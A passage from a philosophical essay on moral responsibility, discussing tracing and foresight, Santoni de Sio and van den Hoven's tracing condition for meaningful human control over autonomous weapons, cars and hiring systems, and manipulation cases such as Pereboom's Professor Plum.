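Shabo grants that this reply may work for Jeff, but thinks it works only because Jeff *decided* to become a jerk. He adds that Jeff is to blame for mistreating these particular employees, not merely for mistreating someone or other. So the reply must mean that Jeff could foresee doing something that fits the general description, and that he is to blame for the particular thing he did that fits it.

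Shabo's own character, Greg the Greedy, never made such a decision. Greg's superiors ask him which jobs to cut from a workforce of 1,200, and he picks as many as he can for a slim chance at a slightly larger bonus. If he were merely greedy, he would be directly to blame. But he is also so unable to care about the interests of people he regards as his social inferiors that it counts as an impairment.

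Greg's indifference began when he changed schools in seventh grade and picked up the sneers of the dominant group without choosing to. He later dropped the sneering and learned to be polished and genial, but he remained indifferent without knowing it. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's history and does not think the risk of this outcome should have been obvious to Greg at any of them.

Shabo still thinks Greg is to blame. Each time Greg ignored a reason to be kinder, he became worse at noticing the next one, until he could no longer notice them at all. To support this view, Shabo describes a second man with almost the same history, except that a few people looked down on his smugness and he reined it in slightly. This man never became impaired, so he is directly to blame for his own callous report. We would also say it is his own fault that he became callous, although he could not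 have foreseen it either. It would be odd if the second man's history could make him to blame for his character but Greg's could not, merely because Greg ended up worse.

Fischer and Tognazzini could respond by making the description even more general. Shabo admits that Greg might have known he was becoming hard-nosed and insensitive, and they could say he needed to foresee only this. Shabo thinks that Greg's actual defect, and the harm it did, go well beyond this. The disagreement seems to be about how much a description can leave out and still describe what we blame the person for, and neither side offers a rule for this.

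Shabo wants to keep some role for foresight because it explains why the spiked tea is an excuse. He tentatively suggests that blame requires foresight only if there was a *pivotal time*, when the agent does a kind of thing that carries a recognisable risk of leaving her without a reasonable opportunity to avoid the bad outcome. Drinking with no plan for getting home is an example. Greg's sneers were not pivotal because he had years to change. Jeff's decision was not pivotal for the same reason, so on this proposal he could be to blame without having foreseen its results.

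### Whether a theory needs tracing at all

Some philosophers think we can avoid these problems by giving up tracing. Matt King argues that getting drunk is reckless if the drinker knows the risk, and negligent if he does not know it but should. We already hold people responsible for reckless and negligent conduct and for its foreseeable consequences. So we can blame Max for getting drunk and count the child's death as a consequence, without saying that he was responsible for his driving as an action in its own right.

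King also argues that tracing cannot explain responsibility for negligence, and Murray sets out King's argument in *The Place of the Trace*. Suppose Pete gets drunk and crashes, without ever having realised that he was risking a crash. He was already negligent at any earlier moment to which we might trace his responsibility, so we would have to trace it to a still earlier one, and so on. If we could explain his responsibility for negligence at some point without tracing it further, the same explanation would work for the crash.

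Andrew Khoury's argument is almost the reverse of King's. He holds that people are never blameworthy for the consequences of their actions, so there is nothing for tracing to explain. As Shabo reports his view, consequences matter only as evidence of the agent's quality of will. Two people who drink equally recklessly are therefore equally to blame even if only one of them hits somebody. Shabo objects that Khoury defines consequences in a way that excludes mental events, so his account does not cover a drunk person's decision to drive.

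Agule goes further and argues that tracing gives the wrong verdicts. Both sides, he says, can hold Max responsible for the drinking as an action and for the driving and the death as its consequences. Under tracing, Max is also responsible for the driving as an action and for the death as a consequence of the driving. Agule thinks this matters because responsibility for a bad consequence cannot by itself make a blameless person blameworthy. A surgeon who competently performs a risky but justified operation may feel a special kind of regret if the patient dies, but we should not blame her. Responsibility for a wrongful act can make someone blameworthy, so tracing could lead us to blame a person who was previously blameless.

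For example, a patient might wake from a necessary operation and, still heavily drugged, insult the nurses. The patient agreed to the anaesthetic while competent, knowing that it might well have this effect. Tracing would therefore make the patient responsible for the insults as actions, although most of us would attribute them to the drugs. Agule calls such people unlucky Odysseus agents, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

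Defenders of tracing could avoid this result by requiring the earlier choice to be blameworthy as well as free. Miller includes this requirement in his version of tracing in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*. The patient did nothing wrong by having an operation, so there would be no blame to trace. But defenders of tracing would then blame much the same people as King does, and they would still need to explain why it matters that Max is to blame for the driving as an action rather than as a consequence. *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025) presents a related alternative, on which someone can be culpable for later events because her earlier conduct caused harm, not because culpability transfers from one act to another.

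Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, argues that neither King nor Khoury has shown that a theory of responsibility can do without tracing. He points out that Fischer and Ravizza use tracing cases to motivate their view that responsibility is essentially historical, so that view would lose some of its support if King or Khoury were right. Murray replies to King that there are different kinds of negligence, and that we need tracing to explain responsibility for at least one of them. If Murray is right, King cannot assume that one explanation covers every negligent act. Max is the easier case for King, however, because he presumably knew what he was risking.

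### Foresight and unpredictable systems

Rejecting tracing would not remove the problem of foresight. Agule acknowledges that King also needs foreseeability to determine which consequences of a reckless act a person is responsible for. The problem is especially difficult when someone releases a machine whose particular acts nobody can predict. Suppose an engineer approves the release of delivery robots that learn from experience how to get through crowds, and one of them knocks over a man on crutches. Her case differs from Max's because the robot knocks the man over, whereas Max acts himself while impaired. But like Jeff at 15, she could not foresee the particular harm her choice would lead to.

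Fischer and Tognazzini's treatment of Jeff suggests that the engineer would need to have foreseen more than that something might go wrong, which is true of any machine, but not this particular man or street corner. The description of Jeff as treating people badly because of his jerky character is very general, but it identifies what is wrong with becoming a jerk, so it gives him a reason not to become one. A comparable description for the engineer might be that the robots hurt people because they misjudge how those people will move. If she could foresee this, she had a reason to test the robots around crutches, prams and dogs, or to delay the release.

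The engineer might say that it never occurred to her. Fischer and Tognazzini consider a similar plea from Paulina, a mother in another of Vargas's cases, who freezes when an alligator approaches her small son in a Florida park. They are inclined to excuse her. But if she is responsible, they would trace her responsibility to her failure to learn about Florida's wildlife before she went, and they would excuse her more readily if the alligator had appeared in Manhattan. By the same reasoning, the engineer ought to find out how robots of this kind tend to fail, and she cannot plead ignorance of what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

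But she might make every inquiry she ought to and still miss a danger that she was capable of foreseeing. Miller argues that anyone who thinks blameless ignorance is an excuse should excuse her, and should therefore require that the agent *actually* foresaw the kind of harm that occurred. This requirement would not protect people who avoid finding out. Miller describes a doctor who knows that medical records often mention allergies but chooses not to look at a patient's records, and then gives the patient a drug to which the patient is fatally allergic. An engineer who knew what test results tend to contain and chose not to read them would be in much the same position.

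If Shabo is right, her responsibility also depends heavily on what she can do after the release. If she cannot recall or correct the robots, the release may be a pivotal time, and she is to blame only for harms of a kind that she could foresee then. If she can monitor and correct them, she may become responsible gradually, by ignoring one complaint after another, even for a failure that was unforeseeable at the start. If the robots fail before any warning, and in a way that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed, we cannot trace the harm to an earlier choice of hers. If nobody else was in a better position to foresee it, the result is a responsibility gap.

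## From owning a mechanism to tracing a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to rule out such gaps before anyone releases a system. Their tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who design or use the system can understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. They present this as a formulation of Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, and they use the example of a drunk driver to connect the two.

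### From ownership to the drunk driver

The argument starts with a summary of ownership, which requires the process by which a person decides to be "an integral part of who the agent is". The summary repeats Fischer's three conditions but makes one slightly weaker. Fischer requires the agent to accept that she is a *fair* target of attitudes such as resentment, whereas in the summary she need only accept that others "may have" moral reactions toward her. An arrogant landlord who expects his evicted tenants to be furious, but thinks they have no right to be, would meet the summary's condition but not Fischer's. The difference matters little in the end, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's final definition refers to "legitimate" reactions.

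They then write that the ownership condition "may be characterized in terms of a *tracing* condition", and explain tracing with the usual example of a drunk driver. To show how widely philosophers accept this reasoning, they quote Vargas, a critic of tracing, who says that nearly everyone in the free will debate appeals to it.

The example does not support the claim about ownership, because a drunk driver normally owns her reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza treat ownership and tracing as separate parts of their theory, so describing one in terms of the other needs an explanation, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not give.

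Perhaps they use "tracing" more loosely. The accountant who moves a client's money is responsible partly because she came, over years, to see herself as answerable for what she does. One could say that her action traces back to those years. If tracing means finding whatever in the past connects a person to what is happening now, ownership involves tracing too.

Some of their other examples fit this looser use. They say we might *clear* a driver by tracing the accident back to someone else who tampered with the brakes or drugged his tea. They also cite the philosopher Frances Kamm on a case in which a captain tells a man, Jim, to choose one prisoner for execution, and will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Kamm traces the threat to the captain, who created the choice. Unlike the drunk driver, Jim is not incapacitated and did not make the earlier decision.

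On the looser use, we can reasonably call ownership a kind of tracing. But it would count as tracing only because it depends on a past process, so we would expect the new condition to include one too.

### The pilot and the collision-avoidance system

Fischer and Ravizza's tracing principle connects one person's actions at two different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need something that works for several people and a machine, and they find it in van den Hoven's earlier work on aircraft. A modern plane's collision-avoidance system can steer it away from another plane that comes too close. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default. They can override it, and there are policies about when they should, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

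Suppose a pilot finds too late that the equipment does not let him do what he ought to do to avoid a collision. Van den Hoven holds that a pilot should check this before he enters the cockpit, or have someone check it for him. If he could have done so and did not, we can trace his responsibility for the crash to that failure. So far, this is like tracing a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash to his drinking.

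But no pilot can check everything, so he relies on the skill and good will of engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If they have let him down through no fault of his, responsibility may trace back to them, or to designers who did not properly understand the system. They had what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a second-order responsibility to make sure the pilot could carry out his own. Designers should therefore build systems that users can inspect without too much difficulty.

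These are sensible views about who should answer for a crash, but they no longer have much to do with the tracing principle. Under that principle, we hold a drunk driver responsible for her own later conduct. A mechanic who skips an inspection is responsible for skipping it, and the crash is a consequence, but he does not become responsible for the pilot's flying. This is closer to Matt King's proposal to do without tracing and blame people for reckless or negligent conduct and its foreseeable consequences.

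The designers in this example are responsible because they failed to understand the system. A condition that required somebody to actually understand it would fail if negligent designers never found out how their system behaved, and it might then look as though nobody was responsible for the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition avoids this problem by also counting people who are "in the position to understand" the system, which the designers presumably were.

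### What the two conditions require

According to the final definition, a system is under meaningful human control only if its actions are "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that at least one person in the system's design history or use context must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. That person must also understand, or be able to understand, that people could legitimately praise or blame them for those effects, given their role.

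These requirements closely follow the first two parts of taking responsibility, with the system replacing the person's own decisions. To that extent, it is fair to say that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recast ownership rather than drop it. They also say that they draw on the general idea of tracing, which lets them look for someone other than the person who acts. But the two conditions differ on almost every point.

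| | Ownership condition | Tracing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet it | The person who acts | At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system |
| What they must understand about effects | That her choices have effects in the world | What the system can do and what its use may lead to |
| What they must understand about responsibility | That she is a fair target of reactive attitudes for what she does | That others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of the system's effects and their role |
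| Whether they must actually believe this | Yes | No, if they are in the position to understand it |
| Evidence | Her view of herself must be based on her evidence in an appropriate way | No evidence clause |
| Past process | She must have taken responsibility for this kind of mechanism | None |
| Endorsement | Not among Fischer and Ravizza's three conditions | In the surrounding text, but not in the two requirements |

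The largest change is probably in who must meet the condition. "Traceable to a proper moral understanding" suggests that the system behaves as it does *because* somebody understood it, but the explanation that follows requires only that such a person is involved. A technician who loads drones before a mission might have read every test report and know that people would blame her for her part if something went wrong, but have no say in where the drones go. If loading counts as deploying, she meets both requirements, and everyone else could be ignorant. The definition allows this because it doesn't require anyone to be able to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't want this result, since they later say that tracing should provide people who are "capable and motivated" to do so.

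The wording "in the position to understand" has some advantages. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 theory excused Phil, the philosopher who came home from London convinced that nobody is ever responsible for anything, and this was a problem for them. Suppose Phil now supervises a fleet of delivery robots and knows exactly how they fail. He does not think anyone could fairly resent him for their failures, but he is probably in the position to understand that people could, since he understood this before his trip. The tracing condition would then allow us to trace the robots' actions back to him, which seems right.

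But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not always keep to this weaker standard. They say that a system may be outside meaningful human control if military commanders "do not perceive the ownership of these actions" because they lack training and experience. They add that a legal duty to answer for the weapon, however strict, does not solve this problem. A commander who does not feel her duty might still be in a position to understand it, so here they seem to require her to see the weapon's actions as her own.

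They do not explain why they leave out the evidence clause. It seems unnecessary for people who do understand the system, because someone who has merely guessed that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks does not understand the weapon. But someone who is only in a position to understand the system may have no belief for her evidence to support. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the clause excluded lucky guesses and, on Agule's reading, also made ownership historical, because it concerned how the agent had arrived at her view of herself.

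Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that ownership requires the agent to "properly understand and endorse" the mechanism behind her action, but none of Fischer and Ravizza's three conditions includes endorsement. Fischer and Ravizza count Fred's agoraphobia, which has kept him indoors for ten years, as his own, though he would presumably be glad to lose it. After giving their definition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system is not under meaningful human control unless its actions trace to "understanding and endorsing" by some person, a condition that neither of their two requirements includes.

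The difference matters when someone objects. Suppose an engineer knows a weapon's faults and knows that people will blame her for them, but argues against its release until the day it ships. She meets both requirements, so the weapon could count as under meaningful human control even if nobody else understood it. If control also requires her to endorse the weapon, it does not count. The second answer seems better, since it would be perverse to treat her understanding as a reason to think the release was acceptable.

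### When different people have the knowledge and the responsibility

When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to weapons, they add that "every action" of the system must be traceable and that one person must meet both requirements "at the same time". They make the second addition because of a case in which nobody means any harm.

Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for how people use it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. For example, the weapon might often mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, and a commander might send it over farmland, where it kills a farmer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility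 gap in such a case.

Somebody knew about the tractors and somebody else accepted responsibility for the mission, but combining the two does not help. The commander can say she did not know, and the programmers can say that choosing the target area was not their job. More importantly, nobody was likely to prevent the death, because the people who could see the danger did not think it was theirs to deal with, and the commander did not see it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame after an accident.

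Fischer and Ravizza did not need to say that one person must have both beliefs. The girl who pushed over her brother's tower learned that her pushes had effects and that people could blame her for them, and both beliefs were about herself. Once we spread the process over a programming team and an army, different people can hold the two beliefs. The phrase "at the same time" restores the requirement that one person hold both, which ownership met automatically.

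Whether the case is a gap depends on how we read the condition. A programmer who knows that the weapon fires at tractors could probably work out that people would blame her for keeping quiet. She would then be in the position to understand her responsibility, and so would meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by changing the wording when they introduce the case, so that the person must be in the position to appreciate the machine's limits "while *at the same time* being aware" that others will attribute its behaviour to them.

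Neither wording is quite satisfactory. If the programmer must actually be aware, she can avoid meeting the condition by never thinking about what happens to her software. If it is enough that she could have been aware, the condition may be met even though nobody feels any need to act. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this dilemma in the accountant's case because she took responsibility for a kind of mechanism years before she touched the client's money. The tracing condition includes no similar step of taking responsibility for a kind of system in advance.

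The obvious remedy is to give one group what it lacks, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mostly consider training the commanders, which could be difficult. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who lists what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon. She would have to compare its accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it could comply with the law in that particular place. She would also need to know whether the enemy could tamper with the software, how well her staff had been trained, and whether they could switch the weapon off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently meet either requirement.

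They contrast this case with a commander who understands her weapon perfectly. She knows that it cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, and she uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, which she does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon satisfies both tracing, because she knows what it will do, and tracking, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. She is clearly culpable, so there is no gap.

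The theory counts this weapon, but not the well-meaning commander's, as under meaningful human control because it is about whether humans remain responsible, and a person who deliberately commits a crime is about as responsible as anyone can be. The tracing condition classifies both commanders correctly. Whether the unlawful weapon meets the tracking condition is more controversial. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system must track *normative* reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates the people in charge. On this view, the unlawful weapon would presumably fail the tracking condition, because it cannot respond to its commander's strong reasons not to attack. She would still be culpable, but only the tracing condition would explain why.

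Veluwenkamp's view may therefore make tracing more important. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related worry. Some moral theories hold that whatever makes the world better is a reason for *anyone* to act. If a system tracks reasons of this sort, we cannot learn from its behaviour whose reasons it is following, so we cannot use tracking alone to determine whom to hold responsible.

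### Later versions of the tracing condition

Later authors have mostly kept the idea of a person who understands the system, but changed the other requirements for that person. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) requires one or more people who have "the capacity" to understand what the system can do while appreciating their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. It does not discuss evidence or how the person acquired this understanding.

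They apply the condition to cars that people can drive manually or switch to automatic. A manufacturer may know the limits of the system and of the drivers who must supervise it, but shift responsibility for accidents to the drivers through terms and conditions. A driver may know that she is responsible but overestimate the car or her own ability to take over when necessary. The case of the programmers and commanders is similar, except that here the manufacturer has made the arrangement deliberately. Tracing requires more than somebody's agreement to take the blame, so the terms and conditions alone don't satisfy it.

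Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that knowledge and responsibility should belong to "the same (group of) persons". The words in brackets could make this condition too easy to meet. If the programmers and commanders count as one group, that group knows about the tractors and accepts responsibility for the mission, so the gap disappears without anyone learning anything. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio probably mean a group whose members share what they know, but the condition would need to say so.

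They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. This helps engineers, who can improve a car's score even if they cannot make it perfect. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) accordingly use what they call an evaluation cascade table to look for weak points in tracing. But we cannot tell from a score how much a driver has to understand before we can fairly blame her for a crash.

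The technician who loads the drones would no longer satisfy the condition on some of these versions. Veluwenkamp describes tracing as requiring a person who has the right cognitive and physical capacities for their role and is adequately aware of that role and of their responsibility. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) requires knowledgeable and capable people "with the ability to act", who understand the system's capabilities and limits. The technician understands the drones but cannot redirect them, so on Calvert's version somebody else must meet the condition.

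Some other restatements require much less. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), on partially automated driving, says it should be possible to trace responsibility for the system's behaviour to at least one human. This leaves out understanding, which was supposed to explain why that human is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* requires someone who understands the system and is "appropriately positioned for moral responsibility". A person could be in such a position without knowing it, so this version does not seem to require that person to be aware of their own position. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) stays closer to the original and requires someone who understands, or could understand, both the system's effects and how others might reasonably respond to them.

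In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) go in the opposite direction. They require somebody to understand the system and also *accept* moral responsibility for its behaviour. This sounds more like Fischer and Ravizza's idea of taking responsibility, but "accept" is ambiguous. A driver may accept responsibility by ticking a box, or by coming to see herself as answerable for what the car does. Suryana and colleagues seem to mean something like the second, because they say drivers must be fully aware of their supervisory role and have adequate training.

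Suryana and colleagues applied the condition to 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its Full Self-Driving Beta. Before Tesla gave drivers access to the beta, it warned them that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they were responsible for staying alert. A driver who read this was surely in a position to understand both the car's limits and her responsibility. Yet Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research in which Autopilot users began to behave like passengers, and some slept at the wheel.

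In the interviews, the researchers found that how clearly one could assign responsibility to drivers depended partly on which of the two systems they used, how confident they were, and whether they followed safety protocols, which they did inconsistently. The evidence is limited because the researchers recruited through Tesla interest groups and personal referrals, and analysed answers to questions about trust, safety and use rather than asking about meaningful human control directly. But the study suggests that telling drivers about their responsibility is not enough to make them act on it. If tracing is supposed to prevent accidents, being in the position to understand is therefore too weak a requirement.

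### Whether tracing requires explainable systems

All the versions that mention understanding leave open how deep that understanding must be. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether someone needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. He says the theory is intentionally vague about this so that designers can adapt it to different settings.

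The 2018 definition suggests a fairly modest answer, since it mentions the system's capabilities and possible effects but not its inner workings. Tracing resembles ownership in this respect. The girl with the blocks owns her practical reasoning without knowing anything about her brain, and a driver can know that her car brakes late in the rain without knowing why. But the driver has to learn this about the car, whereas the girl did not need a theory of what her own reasoning could do. The later demand that *every action* trace to a proper technical and moral understanding could also require more, if it means that someone must be able to explain everything the system does.

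Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and colleagues that shows why explanations might be necessary. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not, and it gives him no explanation. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible, in the sense of blameworthy, for the discrimination.

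An explanation could have helped Herbert. If the system had shown that April's race counted against her, he would have had good reason to overrule it. Kozlovski thinks giving users access to a system's reasons is often an effective way to achieve tracing, especially when the system advises a person who makes the final decision. But he does not think tracing is only a matter of explainability.

Santoni de Sio (2024) goes further in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, in a passage that Kozlovski quotes. He calls explainability an interesting part of a strategy against responsibility gaps, but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition". Herbert's case can illustrate why. His company could have sent the system pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's race and compared the results. It would have discovered the bias without learning how the system produced it, and Herbert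 would have known enough about the system's effects to stop relying on it.

An explanation would not be enough either. Suppose an engineer at the firm that sold the system can see exactly why it rejected April but thinks hiring decisions are the customer's responsibility. Herbert thinks they are his responsibility but cannot see the explanation. This is the same problem as with the programmers and commanders, and giving the engineer a better explanation would not solve it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues similarly warn against treating opacity as the only cause of responsibility gaps, which can also arise because many people are involved, or because engineers do not know their obligations or cannot fulfil them.

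Kozlovski makes a different objection to relying on explanations: there may be no reason that settles the choice. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. There are good reasons for choosing either patient, but they do not show that one choice is better or that the two are equally good. If the system reports that A is younger, the doctor learns a reason to choose A, but she still cannot say why A should have the organ *rather than* B. To answer for the decision, she would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the system.

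How serious this is depends on the kind of responsibility we want to trace. Kozlovski thinks a partial explanation may be enough for blameworthiness, where the main concern is to rule out bad reasons for the decision. It is less likely to be enough if the doctor must justify the decision to B's family, or if the decision must express her own values. He notes that doctors and others who simply accept such recommendations may feel less ownership of their decisions.

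He does not mean ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's technical sense, but both senses concern whether the process behind a decision belongs to the person who makes it. The 2018 requirements do not cover this. The doctor could know how the system behaves and that B's family may legitimately blame her, and still be passing on a judgement that is not hers.

### Training and the past

If any later version restored the historical part of ownership, it probably did so through training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend new training and licensing for drivers, and Suryana and colleagues say tracing requires drivers to have adequate training. Calvert adds that people's understanding should improve over time. A driver learns from experience with the car, while designers and regulators can require more training or change the software.

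This is somewhat like the moral education Fischer describes. A driver who has felt the car drift out of its lane a few times, and has had to explain a dent to her neighbour, learns what the car does and that people hold her to account for it, much as the girl learned about towers. The arrangement may even suit machines better than a process that ends with childhood, because an update can make the driver's understanding of the car out of date.

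Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that social and legal practices help create people's moral identity and make them legitimate targets of blame. This may be the closest they come to the idea that people *become* responsible through a history of living with others. But they make the point while discussing whether existing military procedures give commanders enough control, and it is not part of the tracing condition.

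On most of these versions, training matters because of the understanding it produces. If a driver knows what the car can do and what others may hold her responsible for, it makes no difference whether she learned this on a course, from years of driving or from another person. Even when Suryana and colleagues mention training, their aim is for drivers to be able to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. In Fischer and Ravizza's condition, by contrast, the agent's past is part of what makes the mechanism her own. A person with the same beliefs and abilities but the wrong past would not own it, and no version of the tracing condition has a comparable requirement.

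## Manipulated people and tampered systems

A person can have the wrong past because somebody else interfered with it. Fischer and Ravizza describe a woman called Judith, whose brain a scientist has secretly tampered with. When Judith next sees her friend Jane, she feels a strong but resistible urge to punch her, and does. Judith would have held back if she had a good enough reason, and we can suppose that she would respond to many such reasons in a sensible pattern. She passes the test of reasons-responsiveness, like Frank after Jerry's night of work, yet it seems wrong to hold her responsible for the punch.

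*Selective Hard Compatibilism* reports the incompatibilists' version of this point, that a manipulator can control how someone uses her rational capacities without damaging them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list direct manipulation of the brain, alongside drugs and lesions, among the things that make a mechanism unresponsive. They use ownership to deal with brainwashing, indoctrination, subliminal persuasion and even strong nudging. Judith's case does not fit this division, because the scientist manipulated her brain directly but left her responsive.

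### What ownership excludes

Ownership accounts for Judith's case fairly well. While growing up, she took responsibility for acting from her ordinary practical reasoning, but never for acting on urges that a scientist produces in her, so the punch came from a kind of mechanism that is not her own. But if Judith discovered the cause of the urge and kept meeting Jane for lunch, she might later take responsibility for acting on it.

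The case is harder when the manipulator changes only a person's values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses two killers invented by Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. He was once half-hearted about his cruelty, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and he succeeded. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She remembers what she was like, so the desire surprises her and she thinks it over. She finds that it fits her values perfectly and sees no good reason to refrain if she can get away with it, and she kills George that afternoon. Many people would hold Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers.

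Ownership supports this verdict only if Sally is acting from a different kind of mechanism from the one she made her own. But apart from her new values, she decides much as anyone would. She notices a desire, asks whether it fits with what she cares about, looks for objections and makes a plan. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the psychologists' inputs make her reasoning a different kind of mechanism. This gives the right result, but it makes ownership less useful as an explanation, since we have to decide that the manipulation matters before we can tell that the mechanism isn't hers.

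Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that ownership excludes mechanisms that the agent "has reasons *not* to consider as her own", which suggests another test. Sally's surprise might be such a reason. But the psychologists could also have altered her memories so that nothing surprised her, and that would hardly make her more responsible. If her reasons include facts she does not know, such as what happened overnight, we still need to say which facts about the origin of a person's values count against her owning them.

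Fischer more or less accepts this gap in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006). He suggests that a theory like his could rely on the distinction between moral education and indoctrination and leave its analysis for future work. The distinction can't just be between open and hidden influences, because some hidden influences hardly matter. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has given up snacks for six months and has a few resistible urges a day. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him about one more each day, and Carl gives in to these extra urges about one time in twenty. It would be odd if his responsibility for eating a biscuit depended on whether the messages caused that urge.

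### Professor Plum

Some philosophers think there is no principled place to draw this line, and that manipulation therefore threatens everyone's responsibility. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame simply for what they have done, has the best-known argument of this kind. It consists of four stories in which Professor Plum kills White for personal advantage.

Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* gives the full version of the story in which neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like technology. Just before Plum thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have decided to do. But Plum is often egoistic anyway, and he wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. The desire is not irresistible, and the same type of reasoning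 would have led him to refrain in some situations where his reasons were different.

Each of the other stories is closer to ordinary life than the one before. In the second, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to be often, but not always, egoistic, and then leave him alone. In the third, his community's training practices have the same effect. In the fourth, he is a normal man in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no relevant difference separates any of these stories from the next. If so, Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either, and compatibilism is false.

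A compatibilist can give a soft-line reply, which looks for a difference between the stories, or a hard-line reply, which denies that Plum escapes responsibility even in the button case. Fischer has tried both. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* he holds that Plum is responsible in all four cases, as far as the descriptions tell us, but is not *blameworthy* when the neuroscientists press the button. On this view, being responsible makes someone a candidate for attitudes such as resentment, while blameworthiness also depends on factors such as how he acquired his values and how hard his desires were to resist. Fischer's example, which he admits is contentious, is a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. He thinks she may be responsible for acting wrongly without being blameworthy.

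Pereboom rejects this separation because, in his sense of the word, a person who is responsible for doing what he understands to be wrong deserves blame for it. David Zimmerman objected that Plum's act was neither morally neutral nor justified, so the only reason to withhold blame would be that Plum is somehow exempt. Fischer replied that acting wrongly and being blameworthy are different things, and that how Plum came by his motives counts against blaming him. This is plausible about the abused woman. But it is odd to hold Plum responsible under the theory of guidance control and then excuse him because of where his motives came from, when ownership was meant to deal with that.

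In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer again uses ownership to explain why manipulation can remove responsibility. He still doubts that Plum is obviously excused in the button case, since an urge can be strong without being irresistible. But anyone who does excuse Plum there can say that the neuroscientists have replaced his own mechanism with another, for which he never took responsibility. In the programming case, they intervene only at his birth. He then grows up and takes responsibility for his reasoning against the background of his initial dispositions, as we all do. So Plum is arguably not responsible in the button case but is responsible in the programming case, and the manipulation argument does not extend to ordinary people. Fischer concedes that he has probably not been entirely consistent about this.

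Pereboom had earlier objected that neuroscientists could also make Plum satisfy the conditions for ownership. Fischer replies that the evidence clause, which he admits needs considerable further development, is meant to exclude beliefs implanted by a manipulator. In his response to the review, Pereboom leaves this dispute aside and argues that Plum owns his mechanism as much in the button case as in the programming case. People often behave badly after their team loses, and studies suggest that a bad smell makes us judge others more harshly. We do not usually say that such people have stopped acting from their own practical reasoning. If a brief outside influence took away ownership, we would hardly ever own what we did, and Fischer wants responsibility to be more robust than that.

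To show that the button need not work any differently, Pereboom imagines measuring egoism in units. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units will be enough to make Plum decide on murder, and since units are expensive, they produce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, he would have needed 16 units to decide on murder, so he would have let White live. The urge is therefore resistible, and Plum's reasoning still responds to his circumstances. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that we excuse Plum because we assume the neuroscientists would have used more force on a nicer man. Pereboom therefore adds that 15 units is the most their equipment can produce.

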